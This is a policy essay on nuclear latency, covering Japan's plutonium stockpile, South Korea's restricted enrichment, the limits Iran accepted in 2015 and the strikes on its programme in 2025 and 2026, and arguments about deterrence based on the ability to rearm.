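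### Japan's plutonium and plants

The Japanese government says its nuclear programme is exclusively peaceful. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), by Japan's Cabinet Office, cites a national law to that effect and the IAEA safeguards on all the country's nuclear material. Japan's policy is to reprocess spent fuel and use the recovered plutonium in mixed-oxide fuel. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government advisory body, 1,000 kg of spent fuel yields about 100 kg of mixed-oxide fuel and 130 kg of fuel from recovered uranium.

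The commission estimates that Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of March 2026. Most of it is in Britain and France, which reprocessed Japanese spent fuel and have not yet returned the plutonium. At the end of 2024, 35.8 tonnes were abroad and 8.6 tonnes were in Japan, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025). The amount in Japan had risen to about 9.9 tonnes by the end of 2025, according to the industry association JAIF. Japan recovered no new plutonium that year, so the increase presumably came from fuel shipped from Europe.

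The Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy* (2026) wrongly calls Japan's whole plutonium stock "weapons-grade". Weapons-grade plutonium is more than 90% plutonium-239. Japan's plutonium comes from power station fuel, and all fissile isotopes together make up only about two thirds of it, based on figures in *State of Separated Plutonium* (2025) by CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group.

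The plutonium's lower grade offers only limited reassurance, because the IAEA assumes that 8 kg of either grade is enough for a first weapon. The 9.9 tonnes in Japan are more than 1,200 times that amount.

Japan's plants are less impressive than its stockpile. The country can enrich uranium but relies on foreign suppliers for most of the work of turning uranium into fuel. Its large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho was supposed to be ready in 1997, but the date has slipped 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *1,450 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Newly Generated in Japan*. Japan also has satellite rockets whose technology would be useful for ballistic missiles.

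Japan's neighbours are understandably suspicious. Japan is completing a plant to separate more plutonium, although it loaded none of its existing stock into reactors as mixed-oxide fuel in 2024 or 2025. An analysis published by IRSEM, a French defence research institute, treats Japan's latency as a deliberate deterrent against China and North Korea and a way of pressing Washington for firmer guarantees.

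But the record fits a stalled energy policy at least as well. A government that mainly wanted a weapons option would hardly have left more than three quarters of its plutonium in Europe, or put up with nearly thirty years of delay at Rokkasho. Some officials have come to value the option anyway. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, said that Japan's latency had "very great defensive deterrent functions".

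### Studies, principles and a review

Japanese governments have considered building nuclear weapons and decided against it. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles, a pledge not to produce, possess or host nuclear weapons. His government also commissioned a secret study, which researchers finished in two parts in 1968 and 1970. They concluded that Japan could make a small number of plutonium bombs, but that these would be expensive, isolate the country diplomatically and do little to protect its crowded cities. In a 1995 study, the Defense Agency also rejected nuclear weapons, partly because they would damage the alliance with the United States. Both studies support the official account that Japan chose restraint, but they also show that officials wanted to know what building weapons would involve.

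Japan's non-nuclear principles are a policy that a cabinet can change. In December 2025 a security adviser to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi caused an uproar by saying, as a personal opinion, that Japan should have nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called nuclear weapons a topic "we cannot avoid" (Johnson, 2026, *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*). The ruling party said in November that it would revise the country's three main security documents by the end of the year (Rahman, 2026, *Japan to revise national security policy, weaken postwar non-nuclear commitments*). The revision could include the principles, and Kommersant reported in July that this prospect worries China and Russia.

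Much of the debate over Japan's three non-nuclear principles is about hosting American weapons, which would not bring Japan any closer to building its own. In an April 2026 poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, 75% wanted to maintain the principles and 21% wanted to revise them.

### How long Japan would need

For Japan, which has no surrendered arsenal to rebuild, the comparable figure is the time from a decision to a first weapon. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could have at least a crude device within a year. Fuhrmann, in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), cites that estimate and notes that some analysts estimate two years and others less than six months. Levite and Dalton say "a matter of months". Joe Biden, as vice-president, told the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that Japan could do it "virtually overnight", but he was trying to persuade China to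 restrain North Korea.

In the most specific recent estimate, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, told the Korea Economic Institute that Japan could have a uranium weapon in six months to a year, while a plutonium weapon would probably take up to two years. It is surprising that uranium would be faster, since Japan has tonnes of plutonium and no known stock of weapons-grade uranium. If Hecker is right, the plutonium stockpile matters less than its size suggests, because turning the plutonium into a weapon would take most of the time.

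Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. The short estimates assume a government making one crude device, either openly or at least without interference. An arsenal that could survive an attack, such as one based on submarines, would take much longer. Levite and Dalton warn that foreign experts tend to judge by how their own countries built weapons, while insiders may underestimate difficulties they have never faced. All the estimates also count time from the political decision to build weapons, and in Japan that decision would be slow and public.

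Japan does badly on the timing test for disarmament. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that it needed 12 months to build a first weapon, inspectors noticed after one month, and other states took another 18 months to respond. Japan would have its weapon seven months before the response was complete. Other states tolerate this because they trust Japan's politics and its alliance with the United States, although they have no physical obstacle to rely on.

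### South Korea's missing material

Nuclear weapons have much more public support in South Korea than in Japan, but South Korea has far less of the capability needed to make them. President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) describes the effort to acquire plutonium as an attempt to keep the Americans from leaving. South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but Washington pressured both governments and the deal collapsed in early 1976. By then South Korea had joined the NPT.

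A civil nuclear pact with the United States, known as a 123 agreement after a section of American law, still restricts South Korea's ability to produce fissile material. Japan has had long-term American consent to reprocess spent fuel since the 1980s, but South Korea has never had a comparable arrangement, and its work on enrichment and reprocessing has stayed at laboratory scale.

South Korea may soon have more freedom to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. In November 2025 the South Korean and US governments announced that Washington would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, and that it approved of South Korean nuclear-powered submarines. By March 2026 President Lee Jae Myung's government was negotiating changes to its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States so that it could enrich uranium for the submarines. There is also a civil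 case for enrichment. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, says countries are considering building their own plants to protect against supply shocks.

In South Korea, though, evidence of another motive is unusually easy to find. Many politicians and some former officials call for "nuclear latency" and explain that they mean the ability to build weapons. By Levite and Dalton's definitions this is hedging, even though its supporters call it latency. Polls have regularly found that around 70% of South Koreans want their country to have its own bomb, but official policy is still not to build one.

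Hecker estimates that South Korea would need more than two years just to produce fissile material for a bomb. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks South Korea may be ahead of Japan in the research needed to build the weapon itself. If both are right, an enrichment plant would remove South Korea's biggest obstacle. Permission to enrich uranium, even for power stations or submarines, would therefore shorten its path to a bomb more than almost anything else Washington could allow.

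The political consequences would still be severe. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) lists sanctions, exclusion from the international financial system and the loss of trade and security ties. It adds that a country part of the way to a weapon is more likely to attract an attack than to deter one. The severity of these consequences depends heavily on how Washington responds. Donald Trump said in 2016 that South Korean and Japanese weapons were something "we have to talk about", and Hecker points out that many of the drawbacks would disappear without an American backlash.

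### Whether latency makes a country safer

Fuhrmann describes three ways latency could protect a country that has no nuclear weapons. The country could threaten to build them if others mistreat it, a threat that works on allies as well as enemies as long as they don't want it to have the bomb. It could threaten to build a weapon during a war and then use it. Or it could get so close to having a weapon that an enemy cannot be sure it doesn't already have one.

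The obvious weakness of a latent deterrent is the time needed to build a bomb. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month, and no latent state today could build a bomb in time to stop a war like that. An attacker might also destroy the state's nuclear plants before it can build one, as the United States and Israel have tried to do in Iran.

Fuhrmann and Tkach tested whether latency affects a country's chance of being the target of a military dispute. They counted 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants built between 1939 and 2012, and classed a country without nuclear weapons as latent if it had at least one in operation, even a laboratory. They then added latency to an existing statistical model of disputes from 1945 to 2000, which covers pairs of countries year by year and treats each country in turn as the possible attacker. With other variables held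 at their averages, latency was associated with a nearly 40% lower chance of being targeted. Active weapons programmes on their own showed no such association. Fuhrmann and Tkach called the evidence preliminary and did not claim to have shown that latency caused the difference.

Mehta and Whitlark reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017). They tested measures of latency against a range of military and bargaining outcomes and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

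Both results are hard to interpret because countries do not acquire latency at random. Whitlark and Mehta later found that alliances, long rivalries and economic capacity drive countries towards it, while energy needs generally do not. Threatened countries tend to have more disputes, so if they are more likely to seek latency, it will look less useful than it is. It will look more useful if rich countries with strong allies are more likely to get it, and Japan fits both descriptions.

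Countries are also hard to classify. Whitlark and Mehta name only five of their 32 latent states as never having had a weapons programme, and Japan is not one of the five.

To get closer to cause and effect, Fuhrmann's *Reaping Rewards* (2024) examines how outcomes including deadly disputes, crises, foreign policy and American troop deployments change when a country first becomes latent. The book it belongs to adds 20 case studies and concludes that the result depends on restraint. According to the summary in Fuhrmann's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025), latent countries that were not set on building a bomb had fewer crises, rivals whose foreign policies moved closer to theirs, and more American troops if they were allies. Countries racing for a bomb got less reliable protection and risked preventive attacks and arms races.

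This might explain some of the earlier disagreement, since an average across both kinds of country depends on how many of each are in the data. I find Fuhrmann's study the most convincing, but it relies on a judgement that is easier to make in hindsight. Fuhrmann counts a programme as unrestrained when leaders have decided to build the bomb, have broad domestic support and do not intend to turn back. Historians can often establish this from archives, but a worried neighbouring government has to guess while the programme is under way.

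### When a promise of restraint stops being believable

Volpe studies whether latency helps a country win concessions, rather than deter attacks. A government that uses its nuclear programme as a bargaining chip has to convince others that it will build weapons if it doesn't get what it wants, and that it won't if it does. Getting closer to a bomb makes the threat more believable but the promise less so. In a later summary for the NPS Foundation, Volpe describes bargaining power as an upside-down U, highest at a middle level of latency.

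A rough calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose that

leverage = chance that others believe the threat × chance that others believe the promise

For a country far from a bomb, the two chances might be 10% and 90%, which multiply to 9%. For one halfway there, they might both be 60%, which gives 36%. For one very close to a bomb, they might be 90% and 10%, which gives 9% again.

Volpe finds that a country is best placed to bargain around the point where it becomes able to produce fissile material. Japan was in a good position during the Cold War, when its officials pressed the United States to return Okinawa, which US forces had occupied since 1945, by threatening to keep Japan's civil nuclear programme free of restrictions. Fuhrmann partly disagrees, arguing that being technically closer to a weapon is better for deterrence, but accepts that a latent country must also convince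 others that it is not set on arming. The two views are compatible if a country needs less trust to deter an attack than to strike a bargain.

Japan is now well beyond the minimum needed for a credible threat, and most governments still believe its promise not to build weapons. Openness seems to be part of the reason. Whitlark, Mehta and Eleonora Mattiacci found that the United States is on average more likely to offer cooperation to latent states with open programmes, citing Japan after 1972 as an example. Japan has also published its plutonium holdings every year since 1994. South Korea could be just as open about a new enrichment plant, but it would have to persuade its neighbours while many of its own politicians were describing the plant as a route to the bomb.

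## Iran: a nuclear programme limited by agreement and attacked by force

Most governments tolerate Japan's ability to build a bomb, but they did not tolerate Iran's. In 2015 six powers persuaded Iran to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Israel and the United States bombed the programme in June 2025 and again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. By December 2026 Iran had lost the enrichment plants it was known to be running, but nobody outside the country could say for certain where its most highly enriched uranium was.

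### What Iran kept after 2003

Iran says its nuclear programme has always been peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Brewer attributes the halt to international pressure and the risk of a military attack. An attack was easy to imagine because American troops had overthrown the government of neighbouring Iraq in spring 2003.

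Iran stopped the dedicated weapons work but reportedly tried to preserve parts of it, and later did some research with both civil and military uses. The IAEA investigated Iran's covert activities from 2002 to 2015 and opened another major investigation in 2019, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

Iran had paused research on the weapon itself, and after 2003 it concentrated on improving its enrichment, which it could defend as civil. This suited a government that wanted to keep the option of a bomb, because producing fissile material needs large plants that take years to set up, while a small team can resume weapons research fairly quickly and in secret. Brewer, a former official on the US National Security Council, calls this hedging and puts Iran among Narang's "hard hedgers".

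### The 2015 agreement

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, let Iran keep an enrichment industry but was meant to lengthen its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the agreement, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and American officials estimated its breakout time at two to three months. They designed the limits to keep that time at a year or more for at least a decade.

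Most of the limits ran from January 2016, when the agreement took effect.

| Limit | Due to end | When Iran abandoned it |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | January 2026 | January 2020 |
| No enrichment above 3.67% | January 2031 | July 2019 |
| No more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas | January 2031 | July 2019 |
| No enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | January 2031 | November 2019 |
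| IAEA monitoring of centrifuge production | January 2036 | February 2021 |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium concentrate from mills | January 2041 | February 2021 |

Iran also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and used concrete to fill the core of an unfinished reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons.

Cutting the stock of enriched uranium mattered as much as cutting the number of centrifuges, because most of the work of enrichment comes early. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 3.67% contains about 26, and weapons-grade uranium, at 90%, contains one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. By the time uranium reaches 3.67%, a plant has removed about four fifths of the unwanted atoms, so a large stock at that level leaves much less work to reach weapons grade.

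The IAEA already had a good view of Iran's declared plants. It had routine access for 23 years and made hundreds of inspections a year, equivalent to more than 1,000 person-days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* The agreement tightened monitoring further. Iran applied the additional protocol and let the agency track uranium and centrifuge parts long before they reached an enrichment plant, so a secret plant would have needed a secret supply of both.

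The limits did well on the timing test for disarmament because they gave other governments time to respond to a violation. If Iran needed 12 months to produce enough material for one weapon and inspectors noticed after one month, other governments would have 11 months to respond before Iran had that material, and longer before it had a usable weapon.

Critics objected mainly to the expiry dates. Barack Obama, whose government negotiated the agreement, conceded in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, once Iran had better centrifuges. Supporters replied that a decade of limits was worth having and that Iran's promise under the NPT never to build a bomb had no end date. Iran would never have agreed to give up enrichment permanently, which is the irreversibility paradox that Rodgers and Williams described.

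### How the limits came undone

The limits broke down before they were due to expire. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and brought back sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then dropped every limit in the table, one by one, between July 2019 and February 2021. In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, a level no country needs for power stations.

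In July 2024 Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, put Iran's breakout time at probably one to two weeks. Uranium enriched to 60% has two unwanted atoms for every three of uranium-235, so a plant has already done more than 99% of the sorting needed to reach weapons grade. IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month. In theory, Iran could have finished a breakout between two monthly inspections, but inspectors were in the country often enough that they would probably have noticed sooner.

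A new agreement could have reversed some of this. Iran could have diluted its uranium again, or shipped it abroad as it did in 2015, and put its newer centrifuges into storage. But its engineers had learned to run advanced centrifuges and to enrich uranium to 60%, and no agreement could erase that experience. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to the supreme leader, said in August 2024 that Iran had been trying "to expand our experience by using different machines and different set-ups". In February 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials no longer expected a revived agreement to restore a full year of breakout time, because Iran had gained too much knowledge.

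MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect such skills to fade if Iran stopped using them, but this would take many years. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits after only three and a half years.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in nearly two decades (Alvira, 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). On 12 June Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States later struck the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz and tunnels at Isfahan. During the 12-day campaign, Israel also killed scientists whom it accused of weapons work.

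The strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 Iranian centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the three sites, according to an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, quoted in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Trump wrote that the sites "have been obliterated".

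Inspections stopped completely. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume them, but Iran took no steps to carry it out and declared the agreement void two months later, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran did let inspectors into plants the strikes had not damaged. In February 2026 the agency reported that satellite images showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but it could not tell what the activity was for.

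The second war began the day after that report. According to Brewer, it aimed to topple Iran's government and destroy the country's conventional forces. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The attacks also hit nuclear sites. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil, and attacked American bases and energy plants around the Gulf.

In June 2026 Iran and the United States agreed a memorandum to end the fighting. It required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States to waive sanctions without permanently lifting them, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

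The memorandum did not settle the nuclear dispute. By July, thirteen months after the "obliteration", Trump was promising to bomb Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz that the United States had not struck in 2025. *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Israel believed Iran had put some of its uranium and advanced centrifuges there. The United States might not be able to reach the site. Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026) reports that in September the Pentagon was hurrying to test munitions that might reach deeper than the bombs it had used in 2025.

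### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimated that, just before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency's benchmark for one weapon is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is why officials say the stock would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

Most of the uranium probably survived, because it was in tunnels that American bombs could not reach. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kg is at Isfahan, up to 80 kg is at Fordow, and the rest, which by subtraction would be 74 to 176 kg, is at Natanz. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still get to the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. The uranium is in cylinders about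 the size of a diver's air tank, so moving it would not take heavy equipment.

Estimates of Iran's enriched uranium are informed guesses. In June 2026 the IAEA said it could not give "the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stock (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). It had not regained access by November, and the only site its inspectors had visited in the previous quarter was the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel and was never the main concern. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the United States, Britain, France and Germany said the agency had lost track of the stock "for a year and a half".

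The IAEA told its members on 13 November that it also did not know the exact location of the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which Iran had declared on the eve of the first attack, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It did not know whether the plant contained nuclear material either. Diplomats think the plant is in the same tunnel network as much of the uranium, and the agency had noticed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that the agency fears Iran is moving uranium towards the plant.

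Even if Iran readmitted inspectors, they might never be able to account for all of the uranium. The same task took the IAEA nearly twenty years in South Africa, where it had a cooperative government and good records. In Iran, inspectors would be measuring what they could dig out of collapsed buildings. A tenth of the stock, or 44 kg, is enough for one weapon by the IAEA's standard. If that much were missing, inspectors might not be able to tell whether it had really been lost or the state had secretly taken it.

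### How long Iran would need to rebuild

Estimates made just after the June 2025 strikes of how far they had set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from months to years. A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the setback at a few months. The Pentagon soon said one to two years. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges producing enriched uranium again within months.

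Politics probably explains some of the spread in the estimates, since Trump had already declared complete success, but they also refer to different things. Rebuilding an industry with 22,000 centrifuges could well take years. Enriching a few hundred kilograms of uranium from 60% to weapons grade would take only a small fraction of those machines, and Iran might have some centrifuges in storage or in an undeclared plant. Grossi's estimate and Ratcliffe's can therefore both be right, though Grossi's is the relevant one for anyone worried about a first bomb.

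The war of 2026 seems to have changed this little. Officials and experts told reporters in August that the strikes had slowed the programme significantly without ending it. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations said that "the capability is largely still there". Some accounts still say that Iran could turn its stock into material for nine or ten weapons within weeks, but it would need a working plant to do so, and no one outside Iran has shown that it has one. *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) reports that Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges moving into the site since autumn 2025, but this does not show that Iran is running them.

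Iran would also need time to make the material into a weapon. When Israel attacked in June 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could have a bomb in a year or within a few months. Its breakout time was then only weeks. Iran has since lost some of its scientists. A fair guess is that it would now need between several months and two years to build a first crude weapon, depending mostly on whether it has a plant that nobody has found.

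### Why Iran's latent capability did not deter attack

Iran's leaders had hoped the ability to build a bomb would protect them almost as well as having one. Brewer describes how this hope failed between the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 and the start of Trump's second term in January 2025, then extends the argument to the strikes.

At first the nuclear programme looked like an asset. Militias allied with Iran had attacked American forces more than 170 times by early February 2024, and Washington was slow to retaliate. It also refrained from censuring Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared Iran would respond by expanding enrichment. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the country had already achieved deterrence without a bomb.

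The threats became explicit in April 2024. Israel had bombed an Iranian consulate in Syria, and Iran had fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel in return. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the commander in charge of guarding Iran's nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could make the country reconsider its nuclear policy. Israel's response was limited, and Iranian officials may have concluded that the warning had worked.

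Over the following months Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and in October it destroyed Iran's best air defences and much of its capacity to make missiles. Iran had counted on these to deter an attack on its nuclear programme. Their loss increased its need for the nuclear option while making that option harder to protect. As an attack became more likely, Iranian officials largely stopped threatening to build a bomb, which Brewer takes as a sign that they thought the threats were dangerous. Iran also quietly stepped up research that would shorten the last stage of making a weapon. Israel detected the research, which became one of the main reasons for the June 2025 attack.

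Brewer uses Iran to test three conditions Fuhrmann sets for latent deterrence. The country must be able to produce fissile material, it must have a great deal at stake, and its programme must not be clearly aimed at weapons. Iran clearly met the first two. Brewer thinks it met the third too, because American and Israeli intelligence agreed that Khamenei had not decided to build a bomb. If so, Iran's latent capability should have deterred an attack under Fuhrmann's theory, but it did not.

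Fuhrmann could reasonably reply that Iran's secret research made its restraint hard to believe. But if the third condition depends on the attacker believing in the country's restraint, almost any attack can count as proof that the condition was missing, and the theory becomes very hard to test. If it depends instead on whether leaders have actually decided to build a bomb, Iran was still restrained and Brewer is right. One failure does not refute a claim about averages across many countries, but Iran was close to an ideal case for latent deterrence.

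Iran's latent deterrent failed largely because of timing, the usual weakness of such deterrents. Iran could produce the material for a bomb in a week or two but would have needed months to make a weapon. Israel had excellent intelligence and expected to detect any attempt to build one in time to stop it.

Israel considered striking Iran's nuclear sites in October 2024 but held back, which Brewer attributes mainly to pressure from the Biden administration. In June 2025 Trump let the attack go ahead. Iran was closer to a bomb by then, so if its latent capability had restrained Israel in October, the decision to attack should have been harder in June. This suggests that American pressure had restrained Israel more than Iran's latent capability had, although the comparison is imperfect because Israel also had more reason to fear Iran's research by June.

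### Force, inspection and the motive to rebuild

Trump said in November 2026 that he would bomb Iran again "because long term, it's the only answer". The best evidence that force can limit the programme is the destruction of the enrichment plants. The 2015 agreement left thousands of centrifuges running, and Iran could expand the programme whenever it chose. To use Natanz again, it would first have to repair the plant. The threat of force may also have helped to end the weapons programme in 2003.

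But the agreement dealt with the uranium much better than force did. Iran shipped out nearly all of its enriched stock in 2015, and inspectors monitored what was left. A decade later, two bombing campaigns buried a far more dangerous stock without destroying it. In terms of the timing test, force lengthened reconstitution time by an amount nobody can measure. It also lengthened the time needed to detect a breakout, because inspectors were no longer there.

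Losing the inspectors also makes further attacks harder. Ben-Yishai writes that striking Pickaxe Mountain would require proof of nuclear activity inside it, evidence of the kind inspectors used to supply. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme. Spies and satellites gave Israel good intelligence in 2025, but at that time inspectors were also weighing the declared uranium and reporting how much there was.

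Iran has an obvious interest in keeping inspectors out, but some of its reasons are hard to dismiss. Stephen reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that requests for access could be a way to find out how well American weapons had worked. Whatever the IAEA intends, a report on what survived at Fordow would also show the Pentagon what to bomb next. Gharibabadi said inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently. As long as the United States threatens new strikes, Iran has a reason to hide the material the United States most wants to find.

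The attacks' effect on Iran's motives is harder to judge. They showed that being close to a bomb is dangerous, and some Iranians will conclude that Iran should have built one. American intelligence reported in January 2025, before the first strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, that Khamenei was under growing pressure to restart the weapons programme he had halted. He had also issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel later killed him, and it is unclear whether his successor will uphold the halt or the ruling. In November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, said Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for nuclear propulsion.

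There is still no verified evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb. It may be afraid to try, since Israel discovered its earlier research and would probably bomb Iran again. Fear led Iran to stop in 2003, but it had much more to gain then from showing inspectors that it had stopped than it does now.

Neither government seemed in a hurry to negotiate by the end of 2026. Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, and moved Vice President JD Vance, who had worked on the June memorandum, to domestic issues. Iran's security chief repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. That position still allows Iran to dilute the uranium at home, as the memorandum required. The bombing has made dilution more useful, because with most of its centrifuges gone, Iran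 would need far longer to enrich the uranium again than it would have in 2024. But Iran would have to let inspectors back in to prove that it had diluted all of it.

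## Whether the ability to rearm is itself power over others

Iran's ability to build a bomb did not protect it from two enemies that already had nuclear weapons. Such an ability might be more useful in a world where nobody had the weapons but several countries could build them. Some strategists have hoped it would keep the peace in such a world, while others have feared it would start wars. If it could do either, a disarmed country that was able to rearm would still have some power over its neighbours. According to one tradition in political philosophy, that power would make the neighbours less free even if the country never rearmed.

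### Deterrence without weapons

The idea that potential weapons could deter real ones is almost as old as the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 was an American plan to put nuclear energy under an international authority, but that authority could not have stopped a government from seizing the plants on its own soil. The report therefore proposed spreading the plants among the major countries, so that if one government seized its plants, the others could seize theirs and not fall behind (Ford 2010, *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*).

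Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, used this kind of reasoning in his 1984 book *The Abolition* to plan for the elimination of nuclear weapons without a world government. Schell thought abolition would be safe because nobody can forget how to make the weapons, a fact usually raised as an objection to it. If one country broke the treaty and built an arsenal, the others would build their own, so the cheat would gain nothing. "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation," he wrote. A reader complained to The New York Review of Books that its reviewer had ignored this argument and reduced the book to a proposal to "agree to agree".

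Under the treaty Schell proposed, the former nuclear powers could keep fissile material, trained workers and factories at an agreed level of readiness, and could rebuild their weapons within weeks. He insisted that no enemy should be able to destroy this capacity in a first strike. He also saw a use for missile defences, because any country that cheated would have only a small, untested force against a large, well-tested defence.

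Mazarr (1995), in *Virtual nuclear arsenals*, proposed that countries partly dismantle their weapons, for example by taking the warheads off the missiles, but keep the components and the ability to reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. This is less drastic than Schell's related proposal, since the warheads themselves might survive. Mazarr developed the idea in a book two years later.

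Both plans were meant to appeal to governments that distrust disarmament. Acton (2016) observes that they rely on the same argument sceptics use against abolition, that states must look after themselves. The United States already accepts part of the reasoning. Ford, speaking for the Bush administration in 2007, said that the ability to rebuild might have to help deter cheating in a world without nuclear weapons. The Obama administration said in 2010 that better weapons plants would let it keep fewer warheads in reserve.

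The closest thing to a real test was in South Asia. In 1993 James Woolsey, the director of the CIA, said that India and Pakistan could assemble nuclear weapons within days, and that this differed very little from having them assembled. The two countries fought no full-scale war between then and 1998, when both tested weapons openly. But five years is a short time, and neither country had given up an arsenal.

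### What former nuclear powers would keep

Perkovich and Acton argue in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* that some hedging would be inevitable after abolition, since weapons scientists would still have their expertise. They call a deliberate capability to rearm within weeks a "virtual arsenal", and a more passive one that would take months a "surge capability".

Perkovich and Acton expect governments to insist on one or the other, at least for a while. In a democracy, opposition parties could easily attack a government that gave up its last weapons with no means of rebuilding them. Perkovich and Acton think it is no coincidence that South Africa disarmed in secret.

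A virtual arsenal might deter cheating and reassure allies who would otherwise want their own bomb. A surge capability takes longer to use, so it is less clear that it would do the same. But many countries want disarmament partly to limit what the great powers can do to them, and would see little gain if those powers could rebuild their arsenals within weeks. Perkovich and Acton suggest that other countries might accept virtual arsenals as a temporary stage. Harald Müller, a German disarmament scholar, warns that the institutions in charge of these arsenals would have an interest in making that stage last.

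### The race to rearm

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations who thought nuclear weapons made war less likely, rejected the proposal. He argued that only finished weapons could deter, writing that "factories cannot deter factories from producing their goods." He also thought that a country without nuclear weapons could not credibly promise to protect its allies with them. An aggressor might seize a city in the weeks before its enemies rearmed, then count on them not to start a nuclear war to get it back.

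Thomas Schelling, who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, thought the ability to rearm would be dangerous because it would matter so much. *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009) compares it to the Swiss army. Switzerland does not really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. It is therefore more useful to ask how many nuclear weapons a country could produce, and how soon, than whether it "has" the bomb.

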